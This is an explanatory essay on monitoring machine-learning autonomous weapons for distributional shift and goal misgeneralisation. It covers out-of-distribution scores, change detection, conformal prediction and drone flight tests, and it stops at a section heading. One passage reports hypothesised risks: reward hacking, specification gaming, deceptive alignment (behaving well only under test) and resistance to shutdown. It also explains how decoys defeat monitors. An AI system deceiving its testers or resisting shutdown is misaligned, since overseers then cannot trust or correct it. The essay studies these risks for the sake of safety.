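# Monitoring autonomous weapons for consistent objectives and predictable behaviour when conditions change

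## What does it mean to monitor an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon picks out and attacks targets by itself after a person has activated it. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service in 1980. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), it searches, tracks, evaluates threats and fires without operator input during an engagement. Newer designs add machine-learning software, which gets its behaviour from training examples instead of from rules an engineer wrote. This software can recognise more kinds of target in more kinds of place, but developers train and test it on a sample of conditions, and its users may meet quite different ones.

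A monitor is a component or system that observes another system in operation and raises an alarm or intervenes when a stated condition fails. For a weapon, the condition might be that the camera images resemble the training images, or that the weapon is still pursuing the target its commander assigned. Military policy also uses the word for a person who watches. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, from June 2026, describes revised US targeting doctrine that foresees AI initiating actions "with human monitoring". A technical monitor may alert that person, or act when the person is too slow, but it is a separate safeguard. (A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, a statement that presumably leaves out rule-based weapons like Phalanx.)

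Suppose a commander sends out an uncrewed aircraft and clears it to attack only mobile rocket launchers, inside a marked area, for 40 minutes. Nobody points out individual launchers to it. The aircraft searches with a camera, a neural network classifies the images as "launcher" or "not launcher", and other software then decides whether to attack. The aircraft's makers have declared the conditions it is meant to work in, such as daylight and dry weather, which engineers call its operational design domain.

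### A disputed definition

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one which, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The aircraft fits this definition and would still fit it with a stop button, because the definition expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense does not count a general class of targets as such a group, so a particular formation of tanks qualifies but a particular model of tank does not.

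The wording has barely changed since 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the revision dropped "human" before "operator", but Sari observes that the directive defines an operator as a person. The wording may change further, as the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update.

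Much of the dispute is about the word "select", and Sari finds no agreed account of what selecting a target involves. On one reading, a commander who chooses the class "rocket launcher" does part of the selecting and the machine does the rest. On the other, selecting means only finding a particular launcher, which the machine does alone. A weapon's classification may also change during flight. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the swarm is allowed to search for them one by one. If it does, a weapon that was semi-autonomous at launch has arguably become autonomous because the tanks moved.

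Others object to the breadth of the definition. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) treats select-and-engage as the predominant view but notes that it covers mundane platforms that are decades old. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, would focus on systems that cannot function without machine learning and that use it to make or advise on decisions about lethal force. Their criteria would include some planning software that never fires a weapon. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, would stop treating autonomous weapons as a class and assess each capability, such as navigation or target recognition, separately. Their approach is the practical one for monitoring, because a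 monitor has to be attached to a particular function. The US wording is still useful for identifying which weapons are at issue.

### From sensor to action

The International Committee of the Red Cross report *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) describes an autonomous system as a closed loop of sensing, thinking and acting. In the aircraft, thinking is split between a classifier, which labels what the sensor recorded, and a decision stage, which uses the label to choose whether to attack, wait or move on. A monitor can therefore attach at any of four points in the loop, which are sensing, classification, decision and action.

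| Point in the chain | What a monitor can read there | A fault it could catch | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Raw images and signals | Dust on the lens, snow on the ground | A convincing decoy |
| Classifier | Labels, confidence scores, activity inside the network | A label given with low confidence | A confident mistake on a familiar-looking image |
| Decision | Chosen target, position, clock | An attack planned for minute 41 | A wrong label from the classifier |
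| Action | Commanded turns, speed, weapon release | A dive too steep to pull out of | A well-flown attack on the wrong vehicle |

The last column matters because, as Conn and colleagues warn, a malfunction in one component can have a "domino effect" on others and be hard to trace back. If the classifier labels a grain truck as a launcher, a monitor at the decision stage would still confirm that launchers are a permitted class, that the truck is inside the marked area and that the clock shows minute 22. A monitor on the flight controls would confirm a safe approach. The aircraft would destroy the truck even though both monitors worked as designed, because neither checks the classifier's label.

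### How conditions change

Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. If *x* is an input, here a camera image, and *y* is the correct label, then P(x) is the probability of receiving a given input, and P(y|x) is the probability that a label is correct given that input. Their product is P(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and a shift is any change in that distribution.

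In the simplest case, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A human expert would label a launcher the same way on sand as in a forest, but the network learned from images that included little sand. A single image unlike anything in the training data is an out-of-distribution input.

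Class frequencies, P(y), can also change while the appearance of each class, P(x|y), stays the same. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y)P(y)/P(x), so P(y|x) changes as well. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. On a test range where half of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, it flags 475 launchers and 10 other vehicles, so 98% of its alerts are right. In a district where only 20 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, it flags 19 launchers and about 20 other vehicles, so half of its alerts are wrong. Every image may still look familiar, so a monitor could detect the changed mix only by counting vehicles, and the aircraft may not pass enough of them in 40 minutes.

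The third change is in what an input means. P(y|x) changes, the appearance of each class may change too, and P(x) may stay the same. An army that captures enemy launchers and drives them itself produces such a shift, since the same image now shows a friendly vehicle. An enemy who sets out good decoys also produces one. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, mention new uniforms and changed legal definitions as examples of "model drift", a term they use both for changes in the relation between input and output and for changes in the data. New uniforms can cause either kind of change. A camouflage pattern that nobody has photographed changes P(x), while enemy soldiers wearing a pattern that used to mark friendly troops change P(y|x). A monitor that compares images with the training set will not flag those soldiers. It may flag a crude inflatable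 decoy, but a good replica will pass as the real thing.

The Department of Defense counts decoys, jamming and spoofing among the causes of weapon failure, alongside coding errors and unanticipated battlefield situations. Much of the evidence on how systems handle changing conditions comes from civilian systems, which mostly operate where no one is trying to fool them, so it probably overstates how well a monitor would work on a weapon.

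Testing can also leave a gap that comparison with the training data would not reveal. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate Europe, tuning it repeatedly until it does well there. It may then underperform in the tropics, even though its training data included them. A monitor that checks only whether an image resembles the training data would not flag a tropical image. It may be better to compare the image with the conditions in which someone has measured the weapon's performance.

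### Reliability, predictability and objective

The ICRC distinguishes a weapon's reliability from its predictability. Neither means that the weapon has the right objective, though people often use the words interchangeably and assume that either one does. Reliability is how consistently a weapon functions as intended, without failures. Predictability is knowledge of how it will function, and with what effects, in given circumstances. It can mean knowing the process (the narrow sense) or knowing the outcome (the broad sense). An anti-personnel landmine that goes off every time something heavy enough presses on it is reliable and, in the narrow sense, predictable. Its outcome is still hard to predict or control, because nobody knows who will step on it or when.

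The uncrewed aircraft has a milder form of the landmine's problem. Even if its classifier is perfect, the commander does not know which launcher the aircraft will find, or whether a bus will be parked next to that launcher. The marked area and the 40-minute limit reduce that uncertainty, and the ICRC recommends limits on task, place and duration for this purpose.

An objective is the outcome a system's behaviour is directed at, which may differ from the one its designers or commanders intended. Saying that an aircraft has an objective means that its behaviour would keep bringing about a particular outcome if circumstances changed, not that the aircraft has wishes. In a rule-based weapon, an engineer can find the objective in the code. The objective is harder to identify when training has shaped the flight-planning software, or when the system is an agent, which is an AI model with tools,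 memory and a control loop that lets it take a series of actions.

In a dust storm, the aircraft can keep the same objective but become unreliable, because it still searches for launchers and repeatedly misidentifies them. Predictability can also fail on its own. A learned flight planner might reach the right launcher every time, but by routes that nobody on the ground could have forecast, including one through another unit's airspace.

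Safety researchers worry more about a weapon that seems to work well until conditions change. If every launcher in training stood in a column of vehicles on a road, the aircraft might learn to attack columns. On a test range built the same way, it would hit launchers every time, along paths the testers could foresee. But if it then flew over a lone launcher in a farmyard and an aid convoy on the road, it would attack the convoy. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system under new conditions competently pursues an unintended objective that matched the intended one in training. Colijn and Podar describe a similar hypothetical scenario, in which a surveillance drone tracks aid convoys instead of enemy movements.

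An observer who saw only one attack could not distinguish that aircraft from one that simply mislabelled the aid trucks. The observer would need to see several choices to tell them apart, ideally including one where the aircraft does not attack a launcher in plain view. The aircraft's objective also never changed, so its fault was not goal drift, the movement of an agent away from its assigned objective during operation. A monitor that only compares current behaviour with behaviour ten minutes earlier would detect drift but would not flag the attack on the convoy.

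### What a monitor might have to catch

Colijn and Podar list nine technical risks. Two of them, black-box decision-making and "immeasurability" (the impossibility of anticipating every behaviour in tests), limit what people can know about the system. A third, degradation, is the loss of accuracy as the world moves away from the training data. The other six concern what the system pursues and how: failure to grasp human values, goal misgeneralisation, reward hacking (scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose), specification gaming (exploiting loopholes in the rules), deceptive alignment (good behaviour under test only) and resistance to being shut down. The paper argues for regulation and illustrates these risks with invented scenarios, such as one in which a system told to reduce the sound of gunfire attacks a fireworks display. It makes a case that these failures are conceivable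 in weapons, but does not show how often they occur.

Two of the five entries on the list by Simmons-Edler and colleagues are technical: undetected failures in real-world use, and opacity. The other three are scientific freedom, the recruitment of civilian researchers and arms races, which monitoring an aircraft will not help with. Both lists include opacity and poor performance in unfamiliar conditions. The second is better supported, since Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe "brittleness", a rapid fall in performance outside the training data, as well documented in academic and industrial AI. Only tests of a particular weapon could establish how steeply its performance would fall.

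Colijn and Podar also object to monitoring in general, on the grounds that "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". A monitor checks a stated condition, so it can miss a failure that nobody thought to state. This objection seems right but less damaging than it sounds, because a check for unfamiliar images needs only a good description of what is normal, not a list of everything that could go wrong. The objection is stronger for the convincing decoy and the captured launcher, because in those cases everything looks normal.

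### Kinds of monitor

A monitor can be internal or external, depending on what data it can access. An internal monitor reads signals inside the model, such as confidence scores or activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network. An external monitor uses only the inputs, the outputs and the state of the platform. An internal monitor may detect uncertainty that does not show in the final label, but it requires the manufacturer's cooperation, and engineers may have to rebuild it whenever the model changes. An external monitor can stay in place when they replace the model.

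An external monitor can run on board the aircraft or at a ground station. A simple program that compares the aircraft's position with the marked area would run on board. A ground monitor can use more computing power and compare reports from several aircraft, but it depends on a radio link, which an enemy may jam, perhaps when battlefield conditions are changing most.

Monitors also differ in how they respond to a problem. One that only logs the image of the grain truck helps the engineers before the next flight but does not protect the driver. One that sends a warning needs an operator with time to act on it. A monitor can also restrict the aircraft, for instance by blocking weapon release while the search continues, or abort the mission and send the aircraft home. Stronger responses need less from the operator but carry their own risks. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and the ICRC notes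 that even an immediate stop can do harm, depending on the system and its surroundings.

A false alarm also has worse consequences when the response is stronger. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases in which a monitor raises an alarm, and the missed detection rate is the share of unacceptable cases in which it does not. Aborting every flight at take-off would reduce missed detections to zero, but the Department of Defense rules this out in its definition of failure. There, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and does not mean "never engaging targets".

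## How can a monitor tell that the inputs have changed?

Engineers use one family of methods to check single inputs and another to check streams of inputs. Both reduce an image to a number and compare it with a limit. A single-input method could catch a dust cloud that turns one camera frame solid brown. Stream methods suit a lens that slowly gets dirty, because every frame may look passable while the average gets steadily worse.

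### Scoring a single image

To build a single-image monitor, engineers first choose a formula that scores how unfamiliar an image is. They then score a large set of held-out images, which come from the declared conditions but were not used to train the network, and set a threshold that only, say, 5% of the scores exceed. In flight, the monitor scores each new image and raises an alarm if the score is over the threshold.

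This procedure sets the false alarm rate at about 5% for as long as conditions stay the same. A camera taking 15 images a second would then produce about 45 false alarms a minute, so a usable system would need a stricter threshold or would have to wait for several alarms in a row. The procedure doesn't set the missed detection rate, because the held-out images contain nothing unfamiliar.

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. The last layer of the network produces one number per class, called a logit and written zₖ for class k. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, and the maximum softmax probability is the largest of them:

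MSP(x) = maxₖ exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The monitor raises an alarm when the maximum softmax probability is low. An image with logits of 5 for "launcher" and 2 for "not launcher" has a maximum softmax probability of 0.95. An image with logits of 1 and −2 also gets 0.95, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. Yet the weaker response to both classes may mean that little in the second image resembles either. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes softmax as a normalisation technique that often yields overconfident predictions.

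The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The general formula also has a scaling constant, the temperature, which is 1 here. The first image has an energy of −5.05 and the second −1.05. Higher energy means a less familiar image, so a threshold of −3 would flag the second image and pass the first. An unfamiliar image would still pass if the model responded strongly to the wrong features.

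The Mahalanobis distance uses activations from inside the network, usually from a layer shortly before the last. Engineers collect these activations into a vector h(x) for every training image and average the vectors of each class to get a centre, μₖ. They also estimate a covariance matrix, C, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest centre, adjusted for that variation:

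D²(x) = minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

Two features might nearly always rise and fall together in training, with a correlation of 0.9. An image in which both are two standard deviations above average has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. If one feature is two standard deviations above average and the other two below, the distance is 8.9, although both images have the same Euclidean distance from the centre. The Mahalanobis distance is larger for the second image because its combination of features hardly ever occurred in training, which is what the monitor needs to detect.

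An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train on the same data from different random starting points. Where the training data settle the answer, the networks tend to agree. A common measure of disagreement among M networks is

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

where pₘ is the set of class probabilities from network m, p̄ is their average, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If two networks both give "launcher" a probability of 50%, the disagreement is zero and the image is merely ambiguous, like a vehicle half under a tarpaulin. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50% but the disagreement is 0.92 bits. An ensemble of five needs about five times the computing power of a single network, which a small aircraft may not have. Its members can also share a mistake. Five networks that all trained on launchers in columns may all label the aid convoy as launchers,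 with no disagreement.

Some monitors check the input image without using the classifier. They measure its noise, brightness or blur, or pass it through an auto-encoder, a second network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary images and rebuilds strange ones badly. Ferreira and colleagues find that simple image checks are good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but poor at detecting new kinds of object. Auto-encoders are more likely to detect new objects. But two networks trained on the same images may learn different features, so the classifier may still misclassify an image that the auto-encoder rebuilds well.

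Ferreira and colleagues conclude that current research doesn't definitively show which of these methods works best. Researchers evaluate the methods in different ways and report conflicting results, and several methods that looked good in their original papers did poorly when others retested them. The best layer to read activations from also varies with the dataset. A buyer of the aircraft should therefore give little weight to a detection rate measured on another network, and none of the datasets in this literature represents the conditions of a particular war.

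### Looking for a change across many images

A shift that is too small to see in one image may be obvious in 25. A two-sample test compares the scores from a recent window of images with those from the held-out set, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. If dirt on the lens raises the average score by one standard deviation, no single image would look suspicious, because about one ordinary image in six scores at least that far above the usual average. But the average of 25 independent scores has a standard error of 1/√25, or 0.2, standard deviations, so the window's average moves by five standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. A test on averages misses a change in the spread of the scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, can also detect that.

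Repeating the test creates false alarms. A 40-minute flight at 15 images a second produces 36,000 images, or 1,440 windows of 25. If each window has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, the operator gets about 14 per flight. Engineers also have to choose the window's length in advance. A short window misses small shifts, while a long one delays the alarm.

The cumulative sum method replaces the window with a running total:

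Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log[p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ)])

Here xₜ is the latest score, p₀ is its probability density under ordinary conditions, and p₁ is its density after the change. The logarithm of p₁/p₀ is positive when the score fits the changed conditions better than the ordinary ones, and negative when it fits them worse. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the total from falling so far during a long quiet period that it delays a later alarm. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

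If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the change moves their mean from 0 to 1, the log-likelihood ratio simplifies to xₜ − 0.5. Before the change, each score lowers the total by 0.5 on average, so the total stays near zero. Afterwards, each score raises it by 0.5 on average, so it takes about 10 observations to reach a threshold of 5. A run of high scores will also push the total past 5 by chance, causing a false alarm about once every 930 observations. The method is attractive because a little extra delay prevents many of these false alarms. Raising the threshold to 8 lengthens the interval between them to roughly 19,000 observations, while detection still takes only about 16.

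On video at 15 images a second, however, 930 observations last only 62 seconds, so a monitor with a threshold of 5 would raise about 39 false alarms in the 40-minute flight. Even this figure assumes that each score is independent of the one before, and consecutive video frames are nearly identical. In the extreme case, the view changes once a second and all 15 frames within that second have the same score. A score of 0.84 would then add 15 × 0.34, or 5.1, which is enough to set off the alarm by itself. One ordinary score in five is at least that high, so false alarms would come about every five seconds.

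Real video lies between these cases. Engineers can score one frame every three seconds, which makes the observations more independent, but collecting 10 of them then takes half a minute. They can also set the threshold by counting false alarms on recorded flights instead of relying on the formula. Neither method gives them p₁, the distribution of scores after the change, which they don't know before the first dust storm. They usually pick the smallest shift worth detecting and design for that, but the monitor is still weak at detecting changes that alter the scores in some other way.

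### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

The methods described so far detect a change but do not limit how often the classifier is wrong. Conformal prediction does, by replacing the classifier's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It works with any model.

Suppose engineers want the set to contain the true label 90% of the time. They take 99 calibration images with known labels and calculate an error for each, equal to 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true label. They then find the 90th smallest error, which might be 0.6. For a new image, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.4. An image that scores 0.95 for "launcher" gets the set {launcher}. One that scores 0.55 gets both labels, and the aircraft could treat a set with two labels as a reason to hold fire.

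The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and the new one could swap places without changing their joint probability. Dust breaks this assumption. If the classifier starts giving real launchers a probability of 20%, the rule leaves the true label out of the set, but the sets look the same as they did in clear weather. Consecutive frames also break the assumption, since each depends on the last. Even in clear weather, the 90% is an average, so the sets could contain the true label for 95% of trucks but far fewer launchers.

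Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use an adaptive version that makes no assumption about the data. After each prediction, the monitor checks whether the truth fell inside the interval it gave and adjusts its allowed error rate:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

The target error rate δ is 0.1 in the experiments, the step size γ is 0.005, and eₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. A miss lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits balance one miss, so over a long run the miss rate must settle at 10% however the conditions change.

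The guarantee covers the long-run average miss rate and provides very little assurance about the next prediction. With these settings, the bound that Lin and colleagues prove allows the miss rate after T predictions to exceed 10% by up to 21/T, so up to about 20% of the first 200 predictions could be misses. The first 23 could all be misses, because it takes that many for δₜ to fall from 0.1 to below zero, at which point the interval covers every possibility. An aircraft that makes six attack decisions in a flight would not last long enough to benefit from the guarantee.

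Lin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated cars, with a monitor that predicts how close the car will come to an obstacle over the next five time steps. One car steered through a hallway using 21 laser beams, and the experimenters removed five beams or added noise. The other car trained on a track with one other vehicle and then drove with up to five. In the table, recall is the share of safety violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. "Retraining" means the monitor saved the episodes it had predicted badly and trained additional predictors on them.

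| Changed condition | Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser beams missing | Ordinary conformal | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| | Adaptive | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| | Adaptive with retraining | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Strong noise on the beams | Ordinary conformal | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| | Adaptive | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| | Adaptive with retraining | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Up to five other cars | Ordinary conformal | 0.90 | 0.67 |
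| | Adaptive | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| | Adaptive with retraining | 0.98 | 0.59 |

With the missing beams, the adaptive method kept its promised coverage, as the theory guarantees, but without retraining it missed 44% of the violations. A method can cover the truth 90% of the time and still fail in the few moments that matter. Retraining fixed most of the problem, but it needs data from the new conditions and time to learn from them, and the paper calls it computationally expensive.

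The result only partly applies to weapons. The monitor assumes perfect knowledge of where the car and the obstacles are, so it doesn't have to handle perception errors. It also checks each prediction against what happened five steps later. A flight-control monitor on the aircraft could meet both conditions reasonably well because the aircraft measures its own position, but a monitor on the "launcher" label could meet neither.

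### Two tests on aircraft

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight test by the German Aerospace Center. A six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi that has to check its landing pad for people. It carried a downward-facing camera and a neural network that detects humans, and the team placed mannequins on an airfield to avoid flying over people. They defined the network's operational design domain as altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second and camera tilts up to 10 degrees, inside a set of marked areas. One monitor checked these limits using the drone's position, speed and attitude, without using the camera images.

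The drone made 12 flights in October 2022 and recorded 6,993 images. The team deliberately flew several of these flights outside the limits, at altitudes of 10 and 80 metres, at 15 metres a second, or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The team then picked 587 images at random and labelled them by hand. Across all 587, the network's precision was 0.74 and its recall 0.51, so it found about 350 of the 684 labelled objects and reported about 120 that weren't there. When the team kept only the images from inside the declared domain, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

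The improvement is large, but its size depends on how many flights the team chose to send outside the limits and how far. The figures also measure the network's performance, not the monitor's, so they don't show how many correct detections a monitor would have discarded along with the wrong ones. The team filtered the images after the flights, and the monitor was not linked to the autopilot. Even inside the domain, the network missed 13% of the labelled objects.

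A second monitor measured the brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, contrast) and amount of edges in the images. The team designed it to combine these measures in a Mahalanobis distance. For the last flight, they put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure was at most 0.01 under the tape and at least 0.1 on the other flights, so a simple cut-off could have separated the two groups. Without the edge measure, the monitor would probably have missed the blur.

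The checks on altitude, speed and position should transfer to a weapon almost unchanged, since these measurements mean the same thing on any aircraft. The checks need few resources, and after this test it would be hard to justify leaving them out. The image checks are less certain to transfer, because the mannequins in the test stood unconcealed on an airfield with a uniform background, and because an infrared or radar seeker has no colour saturation to measure.

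Collins Aerospace tested a more ordinary shift, the time of day, on a network that steers an aircraft along a runway. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. The demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and was part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The team deliberately trained the network badly (Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*). They trained one version only on morning images and tested it at 16:00, and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon.

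Three of the monitors estimated the aircraft's position independently, using GPS, inertial sensors and conventional software that finds the painted line. When their best estimate showed that the aircraft was straying, or predicted that it would, the system slowed or stopped it (the next section covers this kind of override). A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, but the system used the result only to decide whether to resume after slowing down or stopping. Cofer shows the aircraft with and without the monitors but gives no error rates or number of runs. The demonstration makes it plausible that independent position checks can limit the effects of errors by a network that wasn't trained on images taken in afternoon light, but it provides almost no evidence of how well the fourth monitor worked.

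It also depended on having an independent way to check the camera, which a targeting system lacks. An aircraft on a runway can find its position without the camera, but no satellite signal can confirm that a vehicle is a launcher. The nearest equivalent might be a consistency check like the one in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), which rejects estimates that don't fit the known shape of the runway. The uncrewed aircraft could similarly reject a "launcher" four metres long, but not a grain truck of the right length or a decoy, which would be built to that length.

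Vision has remained the difficult case for machine learning in aviation. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, expected early approvals at the strictest safety levels to go to small networks that take a few well-defined sensor readings as input, and explicitly not to networks that process images.

### Unfamiliar inputs are not the same as wrong outputs

A classifier can label an unfamiliar image correctly, as when it identifies its first launcher on sand, and it can mislabel a familiar one. For this reason, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that out-of-distribution detection is the wrong basis for a safety monitor. They propose rating a monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. Their experiments on widely used image datasets showed that very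 good results at detecting unfamiliar images can give "a false impression of safety".

A monitor can detect every unfamiliar image and still miss many of the classifier's errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an aircraft photographs 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 look unfamiliar. The classifier mislabels 40 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag exactly the 100 unfamiliar vehicles. It would catch 40 of the 85 wrong labels, miss the other 45, and reject 60 correct ones. Errors on familiar images aren't unusual. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training set often contains images that the trained classifier gets wrong.

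Lin and colleagues found the same mismatch in a control problem. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart in simulation, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many settings, the pole stayed up even though the movements became very unlike those in training, so an unfamiliarity monitor would have raised needless alarms throughout.

Defenders of out-of-distribution detection can reply that it needs only ordinary images, whereas rating a monitor by wrong labels requires examples of wrong labels, and the ones that matter come from conditions nobody has photographed yet. The dispute may also be narrower than it looks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) supports Guérin and colleagues and calls unfamiliarity a rough proxy for error at best, but notes that many existing detectors can serve the new purpose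 too, though engineers would mainly have to grade them differently. For a weapon the proxy has some merit, because an alarm on an unfamiliar but correctly labelled launcher leads only to a missed attack, which a commander may well accept. The real problem is the 45 errors on familiar inputs, and a stricter threshold for unfamiliarity is an inefficient way to find them.

A monitor can instead check how the network reached its answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that identifies the internal features a landing network relies on and rejects any estimate made without them. It is meant to catch images that look normal and produce a confident answer even though those features are missing. (The paper also uses the term "out-of-model-scope", but for missing features rather than wrong answers.) On the uncrewed aircraft,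 such a monitor could reject a "launcher" label when the features for launch tubes are inactive. It works only if engineers have correctly identified what those features represent.

Another option is to find out in advance where the system fails. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched automatically for conditions that made an experimental Boeing taxiing network stray from the centreline, and found some in which the aircraft left the runway. Retraining the network on the results removed several of the failures. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, used the same idea to build monitors. A simulator varies the time of day, cloud, rain and starting position, and records whether the aircraft stays close enough to the centreline. A learning algorithm then identifies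 the conditions that precede the aircraft straying too far.

The resulting monitor can work from the time of day and the weather report. Torfah and colleagues suggest that it may be better to withhold the camera images, since those are the data in doubt. This approach ties the alarm to failure rather than to unusual inputs, and it would suit the uncrewed aircraft well for dust, dusk and altitude. However, the monitor is only as good as the simulator, which won't include an enemy's next camouflage pattern.

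### No detector catches every shift

More generally, any usable monitor can miss a change in conditions. A monitor raises an alarm for some images and not for others, and to be usable it must raise no alarm for most ordinary images. If conditions change so that the new images all fall in the group that raises no alarm, but have different correct labels from before, the monitor will miss every one of them. The captured launchers from the first section are an example. Only a monitor that raises an alarm for every image has no such blind spot.

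More data from ordinary conditions won't remove the limit. Two monitors might behave identically on every daytime image but differently at night. Engineers can't tell from daytime images which one works better at night, so they have to choose based on an assumption about night conditions.

This problem also affects safety arguments. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) concludes that engineers can measure an advanced detector's false alarm rate and compare detectors with each other, but can't give an absolute figure for how many out-of-scope inputs a detector will catch. That would require a representative sample of everything outside the system's scope, which nobody has. If a manufacturer claims that a monitor detects 98% of unfamiliar images, that figure therefore applies only to the unfamiliar images in the manufacturer's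 test set.

However, a weapon is likely to face only a limited number of shifts, and simple checks can detect some of them at a measurable rate. The same paper gives the example of a vehicle component approved only for use in Germany. Suppose that being abroad accounts for half of all out-of-scope cases, and that a position check detects this 99% of the time. Engineers can then claim to catch 49.5% of out-of-scope cases before adding more sophisticated methods. Checks on position, altitude, daylight and dust would support a similar claim for the uncrewed aircraft.

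This seems to be the right way to combine the methods. The simple checks support the part of the argument that needs numbers, and the learned scores may catch some of what those checks miss. The reply is weaker for weapons than for cars, though, because the share of cases that the simple checks cover isn't stable. Germany's borders don't move in response to a car's position check, but an enemy who learns that the aircraft is reliable in clear daylight can put out decoys in those conditions.

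### Why combat rarely supplies the true labels

All of these methods rely on indirect signs of trouble. The direct method is to compare the classifier's labels with the truth and check whether accuracy has fallen. Civilian developers can often do this. The German team could label its images by hand because it had placed the mannequins itself, and the car simulation showed within five time steps how close the cars had actually come to the wall.

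After the uncrewed aircraft attacks a vehicle, the evidence is a wreck, probably in enemy-held territory. Analysts can review the aircraft's video, but they see the same pixels as the classifier. They may understand the context better, but a decoy that fools the classifier may also fool them. Damage assessment usually establishes whether the weapon hit what it aimed at, not whether the target was a launcher. Better information, from an intercepted call or a captured position, may come weeks later and describe conditions that have already changed.

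The labels that do arrive are also one-sided, because only attacks get any follow-up. Nobody checks the vehicles that the aircraft classified as "not launcher" and flew past, so a missed launcher leaves no trace unless it later fires. An armed force might therefore have some idea of the classifier's precision but none of its recall. If sand makes the classifier miss half of all launchers, the record will show fewer attacks, and a commander could easily conclude that there were fewer launchers.

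Small samples are a further problem. Suppose the accuracy of the labels behind each attack falls from 95% to 80%, and the force somehow learns whether the label was correct in each of ten attacks. If it sounds an alarm at two or more errors, it will miss the fall 38% of the time, and it will raise a false alarm 9% of the time when accuracy is still 95%. Hundreds of attacks would be enough to detect the fall reliably, but by then people would have died because of wrong labels. Adaptive conformal prediction has the same difficulty, since each correction requires the true label for an earlier prediction.

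A force can recover some labels by flying the aircraft, unarmed, over its own vehicles in the same desert and dust, since it knows what each of those vehicles is. It can then compare the classifier's results with those from the test range. This would show whether sand and haze have made the classifier less accurate, including how many vehicles it misses, but not how it handles the enemy's vehicles under the enemy's camouflage.

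## How can a monitor override an unsafe manoeuvre?

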